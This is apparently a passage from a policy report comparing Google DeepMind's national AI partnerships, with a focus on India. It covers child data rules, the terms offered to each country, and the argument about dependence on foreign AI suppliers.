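India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 defines a child as anyone under 18. A company must get a parent's verifiable consent before it processes a child's personal data. It may not track children, monitor their behaviour or target advertising at them. Violations can bring fines of up to Rs 200 crore (about $23 million). The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to prepare, so the main duties should begin in May 2027.

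The rules let schools monitor pupils for educational activities or safety without parental consent. This exception could cover a school that uses software to follow a pupil's progress. Because it is for educational institutions, it is less clear how far it would protect Google if the company kept pupils' conversations or used them to improve its models.

ATL Saathi raises few of these problems as long as teachers leave out pupils' names and other personal details. An assistant for pupils would raise more, because even a chat about a science project can reveal a child's name, school, health or family circumstances, and an assistant that adapts to each pupil has to record what that pupil finds difficult. Google has not published the data rules for the promised assistant. The textbook project has a similar gap, since a child may scan the code at home, where no teacher is present and the school's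 exception may not apply.

The 2025 maths trial allowed only pupils aged 13 or over to use Gemini, while the 2026 science trial allows pupils from the age of 10. The Tinkering Labs take pupils from class 6, so a minimum age of 13 would exclude many of the youngest.

For the science trial, the researchers asked parents for written consent and pupils for their agreement. Pupils could withdraw without affecting their grades. Collecting signed forms from about 9,000 families in one city is manageable, but a national assistant that required consent would need a much cheaper way to identify parents and get their consent, including from those who cannot read the form or do not have their own phone.

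## India's terms beside those of other countries

India was the third country to reach an agreement with Google DeepMind, after Britain and the United States. South Korea and Singapore followed in spring 2026, and in October Google made a smaller offer to European researchers. The British government has published its agreement in full. The three-year agreement promises priority access to Google's science tools but is not legally binding. Google's public promises to India are vaguer, and it has offered American researchers far more computing credit.

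### The agreements in order

Google DeepMind's National Partnerships for AI has five aims: wider access to the company's technology, better public services, scientific discovery, education, and security. The company adapts each partnership to the country, according to its *Working with governments worldwide to benefit people through frontier AI*. Access to tools for scientists is the only element all the agreements share.

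Britain's agreement came first, on 11 December 2025, and covers science, public services, schools and AI security. Google DeepMind also planned to open an automated laboratory there in 2026, where robots and Gemini would help look for new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance (the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*).

In the same month, the US Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, for the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI. Scientists at the department's 17 national laboratories got early access to Co-Scientist. Kohli and Lue promised them three more tools for early 2026: AlphaGenome, the WeatherNext forecasting models, and AlphaEvolve, a Gemini agent that designs computer algorithms.

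Google added $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits to its American partnership in July (Kohli and Narain, 2026, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*). Part of this will give tens of thousands of laboratory staff a year's access to Gemini for Government, a version for public bodies. Steven Spurgeon, a materials scientist at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, reports that Gemini cut the time needed to calibrate a microscope from over 90 minutes to about 13. This is one laboratory's account, published by its supplier, but a limited search found no similar account from an Indian laboratory in the ANRF partnership.

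South Korea's science ministry became a Google DeepMind partner on 27 April 2026. Google will set up an "AI Campus" in its Seoul offices, where Korean researchers can work with its experts. Much of the rest is tentative. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) uses the word "explore" for student internships, joint research with leading universities and work on weather forecasts. The company counts more than 85,000 AlphaFold users in South Korea, nearly half the Indian figure, though South Korea has less than 4% of India's population.

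For scientists, Singapore's agreement of 20 May is the closest to India's, because Google DeepMind's partner there is also a public research funder, the National Research Foundation. But Google DeepMind made a more specific promise in Singapore, to train local researchers to use Hypothesis Generation, the version of Co-Scientist for individuals, and to hold workshops. The AI Research Foundations course that Google brought to India in July is longer, at 56 hours, but does not cover Co-Scientist specifically, according to Google's *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026).

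Google DeepMind's *Strengthening Singapore’s AI Future* (2026) also announced the Asia-Pacific climate accelerator that four Indian start-ups joined in September. The start-ups therefore got their mentoring through an accelerator launched with the Singapore partnership, not the Indian one.

On 14 October, Google offered up to 200 European researchers access to five of its tools and $3 million in computing credits (Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026)). Experts had complained that only researchers in the United States could use its most advanced models, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Google diz que liberará a grupo de pesquisadores o acesso a modelos* (2026). The European Commission will choose the researchers from people already funded by RAISE, the EU's programme for AI in science.

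| Partner | Signatory or public partner | Text of agreement | Science tools named | Money or credits | Local facility | Safety research | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Published | Co-Scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome, WeatherNext | None | Automated laboratory | With the AI Security Institute | 36 months |
| United States | Department of Energy | *Not found* | The same four, then AlphaFold 3 and AlphaEarth Foundations | $40 million | None announced | None announced | One year for Gemini seats; otherwise *not stated* |
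| India | ANRF; Atal Tinkering Labs | *Not found* | Co-Scientist, AlphaGenome, Earth AI | None for access to the tools | None announced | None announced | *Not stated* |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | *Not found* | Co-Scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome, AlphaFold, WeatherNext | *Not stated* | AI Campus in Seoul | With the Korean AI Safety Institute | *Not stated* |
| Singapore | Ministry of Digital Development and Information | *Not found* | Co-Scientist, AlphaFold | Part of a $7 million Google.org grant to a health coalition | Research laboratory, opened in 2025 | Safety tests in several languages | *Not stated* |
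| Europe | European Commission, which selects the users | *Not found* | AlphaFold 3, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome, AlphaEarth Foundations, WeatherNext | $3 million | None announced | None announced | *Not stated* |

AlphaEvolve is the most obvious omission from India's list. Britain, the United States, South Korea and Europe all have it, and it would suit mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers, who have little use for AlphaGenome. Google introduced the Indian list with the word "including", so it may offer India more tools than it named.

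The European credits are a common pool, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026), and average $15,000 for each of 200 people. A single large grant from ANRF's AI mission can be worth more than the whole pool. For a team that wins such a grant, India's lack of credits is therefore a smaller disadvantage than the table suggests. It matters more to a scientist who has no grant and wants to try a tool that runs on Google's computers.

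India and the United States are also the only two of the five countries whose announcements include no safety research. In Singapore, Google DeepMind is working with a government agency and MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, on safety tests for images and several languages. Similar tests would be useful in India, where ATL Saathi already writes wiring instructions in eight languages.

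Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from Google DeepMind and other companies. Fortune (2025) raised the possibility that a safety partnership involving joint research with one of those companies could affect the institute's objectivity. In return, the institute gains earlier technical access to the models, which it needs to test them well.

### What the British memorandum promises

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains some firmer promises than others. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering help to government departments, "will explore" a Gemini package for them and "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The promise to scientists is firmer, as British researchers "will receive priority access" to the company's latest science tools, including the four in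 the table.

It is still unclear what priority means. On the day the government published the memorandum, it announced that the science department and Google DeepMind would work out the details. Suppose Google has room for 100 new research groups on Co-Scientist, and 500 apply from around the world, 150 of them British. Priority could mean that British groups get all 100 places, that Google reserves 30 for them, or that Google favors a British group only when two applications are equally good. American national laboratories also have "accelerated" access, and special treatment becomes less valuable as more countries receive it.

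The memorandum lasts 36 months from the final signature, so it should run until about December 2028. Like most such memoranda, it is not legally binding, but the stated period gives officials a date by which to decide whether to renew it. Three years is also about as long as many research projects last.

Neither side makes any financial commitment. Britain has not agreed to buy anything, and Google has not agreed to cover the cost of using its tools. The memorandum does not describe the priority access as free, so a British university could receive it and still be charged for computing.

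Another clause, meant to keep the partnership separate from government purchasing, provides that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in any competition for public contracts. The clause matters because the same memorandum encourages departments to try Gemini. Officials scoring bids for a later contract are not allowed to give Google extra marks for the partnership. But staff who have used Gemini for two years may well prefer it to a product they have never seen, and such a clause can do little to prevent that.

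Under Britain's agreement, the two sides may not process personal data between them without a separate agreement. A similar rule would be valuable in India before Google launches its promised assistant for pupils. Britain's agreement is with an American company, Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Demis Hassabis signed it for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

A limited search found no public text of the Indian agreement, though one may exist. The February post by Hassabis and colleagues contains no rules on purchasing or data. ANRF and Google may have settled some of these points privately.

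Publishing an agreement lets outsiders compare it with the publicity. The British press release states that Google DeepMind will open its automated laboratory in 2026, while the memorandum contains only a joint promise to "support the launch" of such facilities. Outsiders can't check the Indian partnership this way from the February post alone. ANRF and the Atal Innovation Mission could easily fix this by publishing their terms, even if those terms were as loose as Britain's.

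### The argument about dependence

Since 2025, Indian commentators have warned about the country's reliance on foreign technology companies. Their argument, applied to Google's free tools, has four premises:

1. Scientists and teachers who build their work around a tool find it costly to switch to another.
2. The supplier, or a government with power over it, can withdraw the tool or raise its price.
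3. Using the tool sends information about Indian research and pupils to a foreign company.
4. Free foreign tools take users and money away from Indian ones.

If all four are true, a free offer could leave Indian science and schools dependent on a company that India does not control. The commentators were mostly reacting to cases involving Microsoft and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, so whether the argument applies here depends on what Google is supplying.

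At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House urged countries to build on American technology. Google's *Powering India's AI ambition* makes a related case, describing the Indian market as open and citing the fast-growing number of AI start-ups there.

#### The cost of switching

The clearest Indian example of this problem came in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian ties, after the European Union imposed new sanctions on Russia. Nayara moved its internal messages to the Indian email provider Rediff within days, but Rediff could not recover the emails and files stored with Microsoft, Outlook Business reported. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July, just before a court hearing in Delhi.

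By that standard, AlphaGenome creates little dependence, because academic laboratories can keep using its downloaded weights even if Google closes the API. The same is true of Gemma and MedGemma, Google's open models. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences, the country's leading medical institute, is using MedGemma to develop models for leprosy and for sexual and reproductive health, and plans to share them with Indian developers. The National Health Authority used Gemma in a new public health record app. Both could keep running these systems without Google, but would have to maintain the models themselves.

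Nobody outside Google can download Co-Scientist, but its reports are ordinary text that a laboratory can save. A scientist whose access ended would lose a useful service but keep the results. Google has also published enough of the design for others to imitate it.

The risk is greater in schools because, as Ajjarapu and Dhar report, ATL Saathi depends on Gemini and the Tinkering Labs' course materials are kept up to date in Google's NotebookLM. Changing supplier would be a nuisance with 100 pilot schools, but Google hopes to reach 10,000 eventually, and by then thousands of teachers might be planning lessons with the assistant. The Atal Innovation Mission could limit the problem now by keeping complete copies of its materials in common file formats, and it may already do so.

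#### Withdrawal and price

The strongest support for this premise so far came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to IANS's *Anthropic pauses foreign access to advanced AI models over US directive* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone and called the order disproportionate.

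Indian technology leaders called Anthropic's model shutdown a wake-up call, though they saw no direct effect on India yet (ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026)). In the debate that followed, some people proposed a fund of $5 billion a year to build Indian AI, while others called for open-source models (Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026)). The case is directly relevant to Google, which is also subject to the US government. It also supports the warning Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, gave in New Delhi four months earlier about foreign suppliers' ability to cut off access.

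Such an order could also come from outside Washington. Lawfare points out that in the Nayara case the pressure came from the European Union, which had itself complained about America's power to cut off digital services. The Indian think tank ICRIER also uses the case to warn about dependence, but it attributes the case to American sanctions and writes that Microsoft never carried out its threat. That last claim appears to be wrong, since Lawfare and Outlook Business both describe an actual suspension, but ICRIER's broader concern still stands. Hunny Bakshi, a retired Indian Army colonel, asked what a similar cut-off would mean in a war (Business Today's *Now think, if it's a hot war situation* (2025)).

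The June order concerned powerful general-purpose models. A government would have less reason to block AlphaGenome, which does one specialised task, and it could not easily recall weights that laboratories have already downloaded. Co-Scientist, the Earth AI agent and ATL Saathi are more exposed to such an order because they run on Gemini. Their users should assume that access could end at short notice, even if that is unlikely in any given year.

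An Indian laboratory that also had access to a rival company's models would be in a better position if Google ended its offer or began to charge more. Anthropic gives researchers free API credits through its AI for Science programme, which focuses on biology, and in July 2026 it invited applications for work on rare diseases (Anthropic (2026)). Four Australian research institutions take part, including the Australian National University, where a team uses Claude to analyse genetic data from patients (ANU (2026)). But Anthropic is also American, and its models were the ones shut down in June, so adding it as a second supplier would not protect a laboratory against an order from the US government.

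Price has received less attention than withdrawal, and none of these critics discusses what Google might charge ANRF's researchers. Price is a concern because Google has not told Indian users how long free access will last. In the United States, it set a one-year limit in advance on the Gemini seats for national laboratories, after which the Department of Energy will presumably have to pay, negotiate an extension or do without. An Indian university planning a three-year project would want to know the second-year price before building Co-Scientist into its methods.

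#### Where the data goes

A scientist who uses Co-Scientist has to describe an unpublished idea to a system on Google's computers, and may attach unpublished results. This is a small risk for most projects, but a bigger one for a laboratory that hopes to patent a drug or works with patients' records.

Google's main answer is to process data inside India. In July 2026 it announced that Indian companies and public bodies could run Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's system in a data centre in India and can keep it disconnected from the public internet. Questions, answers and the model stay inside the customer's system. Google also made Gemini 3.5 Flash available to Indian businesses through its ordinary cloud service and committed to doing the processing in India.

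These protections for confidentiality are substantial, but it is unclear how much they will help ANRF's researchers. Google presented them as products for businesses, regulated industries and public bodies. It did not announce a free allowance for universities or mention Co-Scientist. ATL Saathi uses the same Gemini 3.5 Flash model, but Google has not said whether teachers' questions stay in India.

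Singapore's arrangement for science may be more practical. Its main public research agency, A*STAR, plans to give staff tools for generating hypotheses in a secure Google Cloud environment that protects their intellectual property, according to MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026). ANRF could ask for a similar arrangement for the teams it funds.

Keeping data in India does not give the country control of the service. Open's *Who Holds the Kill Switch?* argues that sovereignty over infrastructure now depends on licensing terms rather than location. This is convincing for an ordinary cloud service, because Google could cut off a customer whose data never left Mumbai. A disconnected system would be harder to switch off remotely, but its owner would still need a licence, repairs and new versions of the model. Google did not explain in July what happens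 to the system if a contract ends.

#### Competition with Indian models

A Business Standard columnist counts AI models among India's economic weaknesses, alongside its dependence on China for electronic chips and drug ingredients. Free access to foreign models could make the weakness in AI worse. If a state university uses a free version of Gemini instead of paying an Indian company for an assistant, the company loses both the income and the feedback it needs to improve.

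This is more plausible for language models and school assistants than for AlphaGenome. Indian developers already make language tools and could sell them to schools. Very few organisations could build a rival to AlphaGenome, and Indian geneticists may do more good by collecting Indian data than by repeating Google's work. None of the sources measures whether Indian developers have lost customers to Google's offers.

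Google also supports Indian model builders. Outlook Business' *Google Steps up India Commitment With $13 Mn for AI Innovation* lists BharatGen, a public project to build Indian language models, among the recipients of Google's $50,000 grants, though that is a tiny sum for training a large model. Project Vaani, a collaboration between Google and the Indian Institute of Science, has released speech and image data for 109 Indian languages, which Google's competitors can use too. But some of the start-ups that Google funds build on Gemma, so they will own a product without having learned to make the model underneath it. Google's figure for the growth of Indian AI start-ups, over 260% in the first half of 2024, does not separate companies that build models from those that use someone else's.

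India's own spending is the stronger counterargument. ANRF's AI mission pays for models and data that anyone can reuse, and in July 2026 India was running a hackathon for local, open-source AI. *India's AI hackathon seeks to build local, open-source tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026) connects the hackathon with the idea of AI as public infrastructure. As long as this work continues, Google's tools add to what Indian scientists have. They would become a problem if ministers treated free access as a reason to cut the budget.

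The European Union has combined the two approaches more openly. Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia are among the seven initial donors to RAISE, and the Commission will review the donors' pledges every year (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026)). The EU is also putting €600 million of public money into computing time for researchers and start-ups, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. ANRF could copy the annual review without spending anything, and could invite Google's competitors to make offers on the same terms.
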